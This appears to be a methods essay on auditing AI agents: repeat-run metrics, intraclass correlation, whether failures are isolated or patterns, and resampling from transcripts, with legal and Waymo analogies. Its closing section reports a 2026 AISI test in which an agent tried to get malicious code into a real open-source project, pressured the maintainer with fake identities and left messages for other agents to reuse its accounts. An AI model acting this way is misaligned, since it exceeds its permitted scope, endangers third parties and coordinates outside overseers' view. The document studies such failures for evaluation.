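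*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on mock email, calendar, chat and document services. In one task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shared a whole folder of client contracts, including confidential ones, with outsiders. It did so in all ten runs in which it had written guidance on using the services, though that result is still compatible with a failure probability as low as 74%. One run would probably have exposed this failure, but one run of the review-board task would usually miss the damage that Opus 4.6 did there.

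### Succeeding every time and succeeding at least once

Most studies that repeat runs report one of two measures with confusingly similar names. *Pass^k* is the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed, and *pass@k* is the chance that at least one does. If *n* recorded runs include *c* successes, the usual estimates are

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

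where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains, the estimate averages over every possible group of *k* recorded runs. Say the refund assistant correctly approves a refund in eight of ten runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 47%. But pass@3 is 100%, because with only two failures, any three runs include a success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the condition that earlier attempts leave the surroundings unchanged for later ones.

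An auditor of the refund assistant needs pass^k, because each customer gets one decision and the shop can't pick the best of several. Averaged over cases, pass^k is also the share of cases that would show no failures in *k* runs. Pass@k is useful when a user can retry and recognise a good result. It is also useful for some questions about misuse. If "success" means completing a harmful task, pass@k is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in *k* attempts.

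The two measures can differ widely on the same runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, ten per task for each set-up. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gave models eight attempts at each financial task, and *Bank-World* (2026) did the same with 25 banking tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, and *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) ran one agent eight times on 150 tasks.

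| Study | System | *k* | All *k* succeed | At least one succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 15.5% | 52.9% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 44% | 87% |
| *Bank-World* | A Claude Opus model | 8 | 24% | 68% |
| *Bank-World* | A Gemini model | 8 | 0% | 76% |
| *Executable Prefix Values* | One agent | 8 | 51% | 81% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Kimi K3 | 20 | 17.6% | 93.9% |

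The gap widens as *k* grows, so rows with different values of *k* are not comparable. But the pattern also varies considerably among the three studies with eight runs. The Gemini model in the banking tests had both successes and failures on 19 of 25 tasks, while the agent in *Executable Prefix Values* either always succeeded or always failed on 105 of 150. A single run per task would therefore describe the *Executable Prefix Values* agent fairly well but the Gemini model badly.

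An auditor cannot tell from a system's average success rate how consistently it succeeds on the same task. In *FinancialAuditBench*, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both succeeded in 29% of single runs, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in all eight runs on 16% of the tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none. Measuring consistency can also change how systems rank. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single runs, with 58.3%, but second on the estimated chance of 20 successes in a row, with 46.9%.

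Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the need for repeats. When Bjarnason and colleagues did so, the agents' overall scores still varied from run to run about as much as before. In two runs on the same software bug, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in the first and "Let me check" in the second. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole folder and solved the task. Across all set-ups, the best and worst of ten runs through the 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so an improvement of two or three points between two single runs may be due to chance.

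Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from success. If a task succeeds in a share *p̂* of its runs, its score is

(2*p̂* − 1)²

which is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if the runs split evenly. Four successes in five score only 0.36. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Consistency was low throughout and had improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

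An agent that fails every time also scores 1. The score tends to be too high when there are few runs. A task that the agent completes exactly half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and the average score over many such five-run tests is 0.2.

Consistent errors are common in stronger models. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted an answer as consistent if it came up at least nine times. At low temperatures, small models typically answered 50% to 80% of questions consistently. Llama 3.3 70B answered 98% consistently at a temperature of 0.3, but its consistent answer was wrong on 18% of all questions. Repeating those questions adds almost nothing for anyone with the answer key, since the first answer already shows the error.

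### Repeated questions to chatbots

Chatbots' answers about politics show the same variation. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had several models score the actions of US administrations twice a day for a month. Each day's two prompts were identical, but the scores differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points, depending on the model. The two scores had opposite signs in less than 1% of cases for the Claude models and almost 4% for Gemini. Scores from two different models had opposite signs about 4% of the time, roughly as often as Gemini's own two scores did.

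The order of the items changed from one day to the next, which added another 0.08 to 0.20 points of difference. In this study's design, only the two runs on the same day repeat the same case, because runs on different days present the same actions in a different order.

Other audits have reported the variation without measuring it as directly. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) examined Wahl.Chat, a chatbot that told German voters where the parties stood on 38 policy statements. Asking the same question on another day could produce a different answer, for example about whether the Greens wanted to abolish the EU's higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars. These examples show that one answer per question can't be trusted to represent the chatbot, but they are too few to estimate how often its answers change.

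*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) repeated its questions over the campaign and found that the answers changed irregularly, without following the news. For a question about recent stories that might affect Joe Biden's chances, one answer from Gemini 1.0 Pro was that it was still early in the race, while a later answer listed stories such as the discovery of classified documents at his home. The Feynman experiment showed that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, so the study was wrong to rule out randomness in the model on the basis of that setting. Asking each question several times on the same day would have shown how much of the change randomness could explain.

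Repeating a case can also make a chatbot look more consistent than it is. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial services partly because these may store answers and reuse them without telling the user. If an auditor receives ten identical answers from such a service, the model may have generated only one of them.

### Why repeats add less than new cases

An auditor who runs 100 cases ten times each has 1,000 outcomes, but they say less about the overall failure rate than 1,000 different cases would. Some cases are harder than others, so runs of the same case tend to agree, and the second run partly repeats what the first one showed. The intraclass correlation measures how strong this tendency is. If *B* is the variance between cases and *W* is the variance between runs of the same case, it is

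*ρ* = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

If the intraclass correlation between runs of the same case is 0, every case has the same failure probability, and a repeat adds as much information about the overall failure rate as a new case. If the correlation is 1, repeats of a case always agree, so they add no information.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of an average over *n* cases with *m* runs each:

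*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nm*)

The variance of the average result from *n* cases with *m* runs each equals the variance for *nm* independent runs multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the intraclass correlation. Statisticians call this multiplier the design effect. Dividing the total number of runs by it gives the equivalent number of independent runs. Khurdi estimated an intraclass correlation of 0.212 for damage across 100 combinations of a model and a task. For ten runs of each combination, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.212 = 2.908, so the 1,000 runs are as informative as about 344 independent runs. Even with unlimited repeats, the 100 combinations could never be more informative than 100/0.212, or about 472, independent runs.

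The right intraclass correlation to use depends on the system and the cases. Khurdi's figure combines five models, and on his development models it was only 0.124. The refund assistant that never fails on 98% of its cases, fails half the time on 1% and always fails on 1% has a much higher correlation of 0.83. Running it ten times on each of 100 such cases would provide only as much information as 118 independent runs.

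Ignoring the correlation between runs of the same case can make a result look far more precise than it is. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of 50 research questions, and it answered correctly in 77.3% of the 3,200 runs. If the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points either way. But the intraclass correlation was 0.496, so the runs provided only about as much information as 99 independent runs, and the reported margin was about 8.5 points.

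Mustahsan and colleagues also use the intraclass correlation to compare how consistent agents are, but it is less suitable for this. On the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a test of general assistants, it was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5, which they took as a sign that GPT-5 was more consistent. But their figures imply that the variance between runs of the same question was roughly twice as high for GPT-5, at 0.094 compared with 0.044. GPT-4o had a low intraclass correlation because it got only 6.6% correct, so its scores hardly differed between questions.

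A reader also has to check which groups a published intraclass correlation compares. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports one for agent configurations, where a high value means that changing the configuration matters more than chance. That value cannot be used to calculate the design effect for repeated cases, because it compares configurations rather than cases.

### Dividing a fixed budget between cases and repeats

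*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tells auditors to decide both how many separate queries to send and how often to repeat each one. With a fixed number of runs, *nm* is constant, so only the term *B*/*n* in the variance depends on the division, and it shrinks as the number of cases grows. For estimating an overall failure rate, the best division is therefore as many cases as possible with one run each. This is how 1,000 runs compare with an intraclass correlation of 0.212:

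| Division | Worth in independent runs | Miss rate on a case that fails 15.6% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 cases, 1 run each | 1,000 | 84% |
| 500 cases, 2 runs each | 825 | 71% |
| 200 cases, 5 runs each | 541 | 43% |
| 100 cases, 10 runs each | 344 | 18% |
| 50 cases, 20 runs each | 199 | 3% |

The apparent advantage of repeats in the last column applies only to cases already in the sample. Suppose 5% of all cases can fail, and each of those fails in 15.6% of runs. A sample of 1,000 cases will include about 50 of them, and running each case once will expose about eight. A sample of 100 cases will include about five, and running each case ten times will expose about four. Both designs use 1,000 runs, but the larger sample finds about twice as many failing cases, even though it misses most of those it includes.

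Repeats become worthwhile when new cases are expensive. For an agent, someone may have to build a database, write the task and work out what counts as damage. If a new case costs *a* and each run costs *r*, the most informative number of runs per case is about

*m* = √[(*a*/*r*) × (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*]

If a case costs $50 to write and $5 to run, and the correlation between runs of the same case (*ρ*) is 0.212, the best number of runs per case is about six. A budget of $8,000 then covers 100 cases with six runs each, which give about as much information as 291 independent runs. If each case is run only once, the same budget covers 145 cases and so gives only 145 independent runs.

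An auditor needs to run some cases more than once, because a single run of each case cannot show how much outcomes vary within a case. The auditor can run every case once and then repeat a random subset, say 50 cases ten times each, to estimate the intraclass correlation. The subset has to be random because cases chosen for having failed would not represent the rest.

An audit that has to clear one particular case, such as a request that could expose a customer's address, can rely only on repeats of that case. The number of repeats that is enough for an overall estimate may be far too few. Li and colleagues chose five runs per task after a pilot with 30. Across 40 tasks, the average scores from five runs had a correlation of 0.92 with those from the pilot. But on six of those tasks the two averages differed by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1 for ordinary tasks and from −1 to 1 for safety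 tasks.

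## Deciding whether a failure is isolated or part of a pattern

A failure is isolated if it is unlikely to recur under the same or similar conditions. It is part of a pattern if, for a particular case, kind of case, group of users or period, it recurs at a rate that matters. The number of recorded failures is a poor guide to the chance of recurrence. Suppose the refund assistant refuses a return on day 45 and cites a 30-day limit, although the shop allows 60 days. If the auditor finds the 30-day limit in the assistant's instructions, this one refusal is enough to establish a pattern, because the assistant will probably refuse most returns between day 31 and day 60. By contrast, an assistant that handles 10,000 requests a month, with a 1% chance of failing on each, will produce about 100 failures a month, but any one of those requests would almost certainly succeed if rerun.

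Which failure rate matters depends on the harm. For example, if every request the shop receives had a 1% chance of leaking a stranger's address, that would be a pattern.

### Three systems with the same failure rate

System A always fails on 1% of its cases and never on the rest. System B has a 1% chance of failing on each case. System C fails 20% of the time on 5% of its cases and never on the others. All three fail in 1% of uses. If an auditor draws 10,000 different cases at random for each system and sees one output per case, each log will contain about 100 failures, so the auditor can't tell from the number of failures which system produced which log.

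The auditor can learn more by rerunning each failed case five times:

| System | Chance that a failed case fails again on a fresh run | Chance of no repeat in five reruns | Failures in 500 reruns of 100 failed cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100% | 0% | 500 |
| B | 1% | 95% | about 5 |
| C | 20% | 33% | about 100 |

An auditor can easily identify the system from the pooled reruns of 100 failed cases, but may not be able to from the reruns of just one. In system C, about a third of failed cases don't fail again when rerun, so a failure that is part of a pattern can look isolated. An auditor who initially thought B and C equally likely should still give C about a one in four chance after five reruns without a failure.

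More reruns help. With 14, a failed case from system C has only a 4% chance of showing no repeat. But system B would now show at least one repeat 13% of the time, so a single repeat is not decisive either. Two or more repeats in 14 would be good evidence, since they happen 80% of the time with C and less than 1% of the time with B. The auditor has to leave the original failure out of the count, because it is the reason the case was chosen. Including it would turn five clean reruns of system B into one failure in six runs, or 17%.

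For any system, if case *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of uses and fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that a fresh run on a randomly chosen failure's case also fails is

*r* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ² / Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

The probabilities are squared because a case that fails often is also more likely to appear among the recorded failures. The same quantity equals *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall failure rate and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation between runs of the same case. The intraclass correlation is 1 for System A, 0 for B, and 0.19 for C.

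Khurdi's estimate for damage by office agents was 0.212, close to that for system C. System C has one failure rate on its risky cases and no failures elsewhere, and the office agents' results fit that pattern fairly well. Among the 13 model-task combinations that did damage in development, damage rates varied no more than chance would produce if all 13 had the same underlying rate. However, 13 combinations are too few to rule out real differences, and rates for the seven damaging combinations from the later models did vary more than chance would produce.

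### Finding out how far a failure extends

Reruns of one case show whether that case fails again. A pattern may cover many cases that each fail only occasionally, so the auditor has to look further:

1. Rerun the case exactly as recorded.
2. Change the wording and the details, one at a time, and run each version repeatedly.
3. Search the records for other cases that share the features that seem to matter, and check those outcomes.
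4. Test whether failures in a random sample cluster by type of input, group of users or time.

Say the refund assistant refused a customer in Spain who had paid in euros for a lamp. The customer bought it on 3 April, wrote the date as 03/04, and asked for a refund on 20 April, within a 30-day limit. The assistant replied that the deadline had passed. The auditor runs five versions of the request 20 times each (the numbers are invented):

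| Version of the request | Wrong refusals in 20 runs |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 9 |
| Same facts, different wording | 8 |
| A coat instead of a lamp | 10 |
| Paid in dollars, date written as 04/03 | 0 |
| Paid in euros, date written as "3 April" | 0 |

If the changes made no difference, a gap as large as nine against zero would appear in only about one comparison in 800. The dollar version changes both the currency and the date, so it can't show which one caused the refusals. The last version changes only the date, and the refusals stop. The assistant was apparently reading 03/04 as 4 March. The auditor should therefore search for requests with the day written first, including those from customers who paid in dollars, rather than for all requests in a foreign currency.

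Searching for similar cases matters most when each case has a low chance of failing. If every request with an ambiguous date fails on 2% of runs, five reruns of one such request will produce no failures about 90% of the time, but 300 different requests of that kind should contain about six failures.

### Testing for clusters

To test for clustering, the auditor asks how often chance alone would put so many failures in one group. Take the auditor who checked 1,000 random refund decisions and found 30 wrong. If 50 of the 1,000 requests were in a foreign currency, and currency had no effect, about 1.5 of the 30 failures should fall among them. Suppose there were five. With *N* outcomes, *n* failures and a group of size *K*, the chance of exactly *k* failures in the group is

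*P*(*k*) = C(*K*, *k*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *k*) / C(*N*, *n*)

The chances of five or more add up to 1.4%. This is a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the group made no difference. It is not the probability that the cluster arose by chance.

The test assumes that each outcome comes from a separate case. If one customer sent the same request five times and the assistant refused it each time, the auditor has found one case that fails repeatedly, which isn't evidence of a wider problem with foreign currency. Counting each customer once avoids this mistake.

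Failures can also cluster in time. A database outage one afternoon might cause a dozen wrong refusals in three hours and none afterwards, a pattern limited to that period. A burst of failures may also mean that the provider changed the model, but establishing that requires a different comparison.

### How searching many groups produces false patterns

A *p*-value of 1.4% is fairly strong evidence if the auditor tested only the foreign-currency group, but weak evidence if the auditor tested 40 groups. If none of the 40 groups has a real effect, and the tests are independent with a 5% chance of a false alarm each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

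The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 40 groups, a cluster counts as a pattern only if its *p*-value is below 0.125%. This limits the chance of finding any false pattern to at most 5%, but it misses many real ones.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. The auditor ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and gives rank *k* a limit of 5% × *k*/40. The auditor then finds the lowest-placed group whose *p*-value is within its limit, and reports that group and every group ranked above it. In an invented example, the other 36 groups all have *p*-values above 5%:

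| Rank | Group | *p*-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ambiguous dates | 0.04% | 0.125% | 0.125% |
| 2 | Gift refunds | 0.27% | 0.125% | 0.25% |
| 3 | Orders with a discount code | 0.30% | 0.125% | 0.375% |
| 4 | Foreign currency | 1.4% | 0.125% | 0.5% |

The auditor reports only ambiguous dates under Bonferroni, but reports the top three groups under Benjamini–Hochberg. Gift refunds are slightly over their limit but are included because discount codes, ranked below them, are within theirs. Benjamini–Hochberg also gives a weaker guarantee. Over many audits, an average of at most 5% of the groups reported will be false patterns, provided that the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

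Groups often overlap. For example, many gift refunds also arrive in January. To account for this, the auditor can run a program that reassigns the 30 failure marks at random among the 1,000 requests, tests all 40 groups again and records the smallest *p*-value. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how small the smallest *p*-value usually gets by chance when the groups overlap as they do in the real data.

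None of these corrections works if the auditor defines the group after reading the failures. Three wrong refusals may all involve orders over $200 that customers placed on a Sunday, but an auditor who notices this has passed over hundreds of other possible descriptions, and nobody can count them to correct for them. The auditor can instead write down the suspected group and then check a fresh sample from it. For foreign currency, which was not significant under either correction, the auditor might check another 200 requests. At the overall failure rate of 3%, about six should fail. If 20 fail, chance is a very poor explanation. This result needs no correction because the auditor planned a single test.

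A cluster that fails the test may still be real. The assistant might fail on 9% of one group's requests, three times its rate for everyone else. If only ten of the 1,000 requests in the sample came from that group, there is a 39% chance that the sample contains no failures for the group.

### The presumption in financial auditing

Financial auditors have long had to decide whether an error in one invoice is isolated or likely to recur in the invoices they did not check. International Standard on Auditing 530 calls an error an anomaly if it is demonstrably not representative of the errors in the population. The British audit regulator's edition, the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), describes anomalies as arising only in "extremely rare circumstances". To treat an error as an anomaly, the auditor must obtain "a high degree of certainty" that it is not representative, by doing further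 work that shows it does not affect the rest of the population. Ireland's edition, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), defines an anomaly in the same way.

Whether an auditor treats an error as isolated or representative can greatly change the estimated total error. Suppose an auditor checks 100 of 10,000 similar invoices and finds one overstated by $500. If the error is representative, the best estimate of the total overstatement is about $50,000. If it is an anomaly, the auditor can leave it out of the projection and count only the $500. To justify that, the auditor might show that the error came from a price file that a clerk loaded on one day, and then check every other invoice from that day.

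Under this standard, if a failure happened because the model was unlucky, the auditor has reason to project it rather than exclude it. Tokens are sampled randomly in every run, so random sampling cannot explain why a failure would be confined to one. System B's failures are isolated, because a rerun of the same case will probably succeed, but they are not anomalies, because together they are what a 1% failure rate would produce.

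When errors share a feature, such as type of transaction, location, product line or period, the FRC edition of the standard suggests that the auditor identify every item with that feature and extend the checks to those items. If an item's documents are lost and no other check is possible, the auditor must treat the item as an error. Someone auditing an AI system under that rule would count a sampled request as a failure if its log was missing and nothing else could be used to check it.

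The standard's rules treat missing a real problem as the worse mistake, because it is more likely to lead to a wrong opinion. An auditor who finds a problem where none exists usually does extra work, which then shows that the first conclusion was incorrect.

### The burden of proof in discrimination law

American discrimination law puts the burden of proof on the party alleging a pattern. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government accused a trucking company of a "pattern or practice" of keeping Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of its better-paid long-distance driving jobs. The government had to show that discrimination was the company's standard operating procedure, not just that isolated acts had occurred. It had to meet the ordinary civil standard of proof, that the claim is more likely true than not.

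The opinion, on FindLaw, relies on both statistics and individual accounts. In March 1971, the company had 6,472 employees, of whom 314 were Black and 257 had Spanish surnames. If the 1,828 long-distance drivers had matched the makeup of the whole workforce, about 89 would have been Black and 73 Spanish-surnamed. The actual numbers were eight and five. Witnesses also described more than 40 instances of discrimination, which in the Court's words "brought the cold numbers convincingly to life". The Court could see the scale of the disparity from the statistics and how it came about from the accounts. An auditor can combine a cluster test with a close reading of the failed cases in the same way.

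The company argued that its workforce still reflected hiring from before the law took effect, because it had hired few drivers since. The Court rejected this explanation because the company had continued to hire many drivers, nearly all of them white. The company later hired more minority workers, but the Court held that this did not erase the earlier discrimination. Likewise, repairing an AI system does not make its earlier failures isolated.

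Any such comparison needs the right population. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a school district's teachers should be compared with qualified teachers in the local labour market. It also held that the district must have a chance to respond with figures on its hiring after the law began to apply to it. If 40% of the refund assistant's failures involve a foreign currency, the auditor needs to know what share of all requests involve one, in the same period and under the same version.

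Proof of a pattern does not identify everyone it harmed. In *Teamsters*, the trial court had found no evidence either way about individual harm to more than 300 workers. The Supreme Court held that minority workers who had applied for the jobs since the law took effect were entitled to relief unless the company could show that it had turned them down for another reason. Workers who had never applied had to prove that they would have applied if not for the discrimination. A shop that adopted a similar rule would presume every refusal in the pattern wrong until it had checked the order.

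### Waymo cars and school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around it while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency acted on one media report and thought other incidents very likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. This inference is sound because the cars share a driving system and a news outlet is unlikely to have learned of the only such event, though mileage alone could not show how often such events happened.

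Waymo's engineers found the cause that October while investigating a rise in such events. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traces the behaviour to a software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the software then sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting at a school bus as being in the way and moved it on. So the failure was tied to one kind of case and to the period since the release. Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

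Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, reports 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five do not prove that the updates failed, because some of the cars may not have had them yet. In early December, the school district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that two or three more violations followed. A test that short could not have shown much, because even 100 correct stops would have left a failure rate of up to 3% possible.

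*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin had documented 23 school-bus incidents by late January 2026 and Atlanta nine. Waymo's safety chief responded that the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country. If "thousands" means 3,000, Austin's 1.5 violations a week would be one in 2,000. But this divides one school district's violations by the whole country's encounters, so Austin's own rate could be much higher. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked for the missing number, how many times each car had met a stopped school bus. It also asked for the software version, time, location and cause of every incident, which an investigator needs to test for clusters.

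*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo also maintained that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. That comparison is relevant to whether the failure rate is acceptable, but it doesn't show that the failures are isolated.

An incident on 12 January 2026 shows why an auditor should define a pattern by its outcome before looking for a cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. The car then sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles. The cause was apparently different from the fault that Waymo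 had already repaired. Someone who sorted incidents by cause might therefore have called this one isolated, even though a Waymo car had again passed a school bus that was loading children.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the repair date. The repair therefore did not end the failures, but the rate may have fallen. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and almost a year had passed since the repair, so most incidents could fall after it even if they had become much rarer.

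The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. The strength of this evidence depends on how many stopped buses the cars encountered. If they met 2,000 a week in the roughly 20 school weeks since then, 40,000 encounters without a violation would put the upper bound on the violation rate at about one in 13,000. But a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, so the true bound is higher.

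### Choosing which mistake to risk

The three fields start from different assumptions and so tolerate different mistakes:

| Decision | Starting assumption | What changes it | Mistake the rule tolerates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excluding an error from a financial auditor's projection | The error represents the population | A high degree of certainty that it does not | Treating an isolated error as part of a pattern |
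| Finding a pattern of discrimination | There is no pattern | Evidence that a pattern is more likely than not | Missing a pattern when the evidence is evenly balanced |
| Opening a vehicle investigation | One credible report can be enough | Findings that clear the vehicle | Investigating an isolated event |
| Requiring a vehicle repair | The vehicles may stay on the road | Evidence of a safety defect | Leaving a defect on the road while the evidence comes in |

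The differences make sense given what follows from each decision. A financial auditor who wrongly suspects a pattern loses some time, whereas a court that wrongly finds one imposes remedies on an innocent employer. If a false alarm costs *c* and a missed pattern costs *L*, treating the failure as a pattern is the cheaper choice whenever the probability of a pattern is above

*c* / (*c* + *L*)

In the earlier example, system C failed once and then passed five reruns, which left a probability of about 26% that the failure was part of a pattern. The auditor should therefore keep investigating if missing a pattern would be more than about three times as bad as investigating needlessly. Most harms to customers easily meet that condition.

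A rare failure can also be unacceptable without being part of a pattern. Suppose the refund assistant sends one customer a stranger's address in its first month, and nobody can reproduce the failure. The shop had decided to tolerate one leak in 120,000 requests. At exactly that rate, the chance of at least one leak in the first 10,000 requests is 8%, so this leak is not strong evidence that the assistant exceeds the threshold. But it still exposed the stranger's address. Under a similar rule, financial auditors may leave an anomaly out of the projection, but they must still add it to the total if nobody has corrected it.

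Whether the leak was isolated still matters for the remedy. If it belongs to a pattern, the shop can fix whatever triggers it. If it is isolated, there may be no trigger to find, and the shop has to block the action itself, for instance with ordinary code that stops any message containing another customer's address. Khurdi reaches a similar conclusion about agents that make irreversible changes. No task in Khurdi's experiment failed every time, so testing cannot reliably identify the dangerous tasks. The safeguard therefore has to act in every run, just before the change takes effect. Khurdi has not yet built or tested one.

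## Investigating a serious failure by re-running it from its record

Some failures happen far into runs that are too long to repeat many times. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its test records, each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the harmful decisions depended on what had happened earlier in the run. Instead of repeating the whole run, an auditor can restart the model many times from a chosen point in the recorded transcript, a method called resampling. This gives an estimate of how often the model would make the same decision again and helps show what the decision depended on.

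### How resampling works

Suppose the refund assistant pays a refund to the wrong customer. The transcript shows that it searched for a surname, found two customers, and picked the one who had not asked for a refund. The auditor investigates as follows:

1. Cut the transcript just before the decision, so that the model has the same text in front of it as it had then.
2. Restart the model from there, say 100 times, and count how often it picks the wrong customer.
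3. Change one piece of evidence in the transcript and restart it another 100 times.
4. If the continuation lasts for more than one step, supply the tool responses. The real tools may be gone or unsafe to use, so another AI model usually invents the responses.
5. Grade all the continuations in the same way and compare the rates.

Suppose the assistant picks the wrong customer in 60 of the 100 unchanged restarts. It does so in 58 of 100 when the auditor changes the product, and in 4 of 100 when the auditor instead adds each customer's email address to the search result. The missing email address clearly mattered. The product probably didn't, because with 100 restarts of each version, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance. With 25 restarts of each, that threshold would be about twice as high.

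The 60% is not the assistant's failure rate. It is the chance of failure given one particular history, *h*, which is everything in the transcript up to the cut. The rate over all runs is

*P*(failure) = Σ *P*(*h*) × *P*(failure | *h*)

where the sum covers every history that a run could have. If one request in 200 leads to a search with two matching customers, and all of these searches resemble the recorded one, this failure happens in 0.5% × 60%, or 0.3%, of runs. The auditor can't get the one in 200 from the transcript of a single failure.

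The auditor can also rebuild the whole scenario by writing a new task with the same important features and running the model on it from the beginning. The model then makes every decision itself, so the failure rate includes both the chance of reaching the dangerous point and the chance of failing there. But the auditor has to invent all the surroundings, and the failure rate depends on how they are written.

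### The UK AI Security Institute's July incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was giving AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. To measure what the models could do, it had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. In the most serious run, an agent using Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

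AISI's *Incident Report* gives the number of runs and of unsanctioned actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs affected:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
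| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The 19 actions are a poor basis for estimating a rate, because most of them were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) adds that the split of 17 to two between the models is "a count, not a rate", because AISI had not shown that it tested them under matching conditions.

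It is better to count affected runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the runs were independent, the true rate for Mythos 5 under these conditions would probably be between 10% and 36%. If both models were also tested under the same conditions, chance alone would split the ten affected runs this unevenly only about 2% of the time.

But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* (Thubron) reports that even the GPT-5.6 Sol agent broke into an account that another AI agent had created. If one Mythos 5 agent had started the activity and the other eight had only followed it, the nine runs would be evidence of one spontaneous failure in 43. To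 keep runs independent, a tester has to remove anything a run leaves on the public internet, as well as reset the test system.

The runs also differed in their setup. They used two simulated networks, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. The mistake does not explain all the unsanctioned actions, because AISI also saw them in runs with the necessary instructions. An auditor would report these two groups of runs separately.

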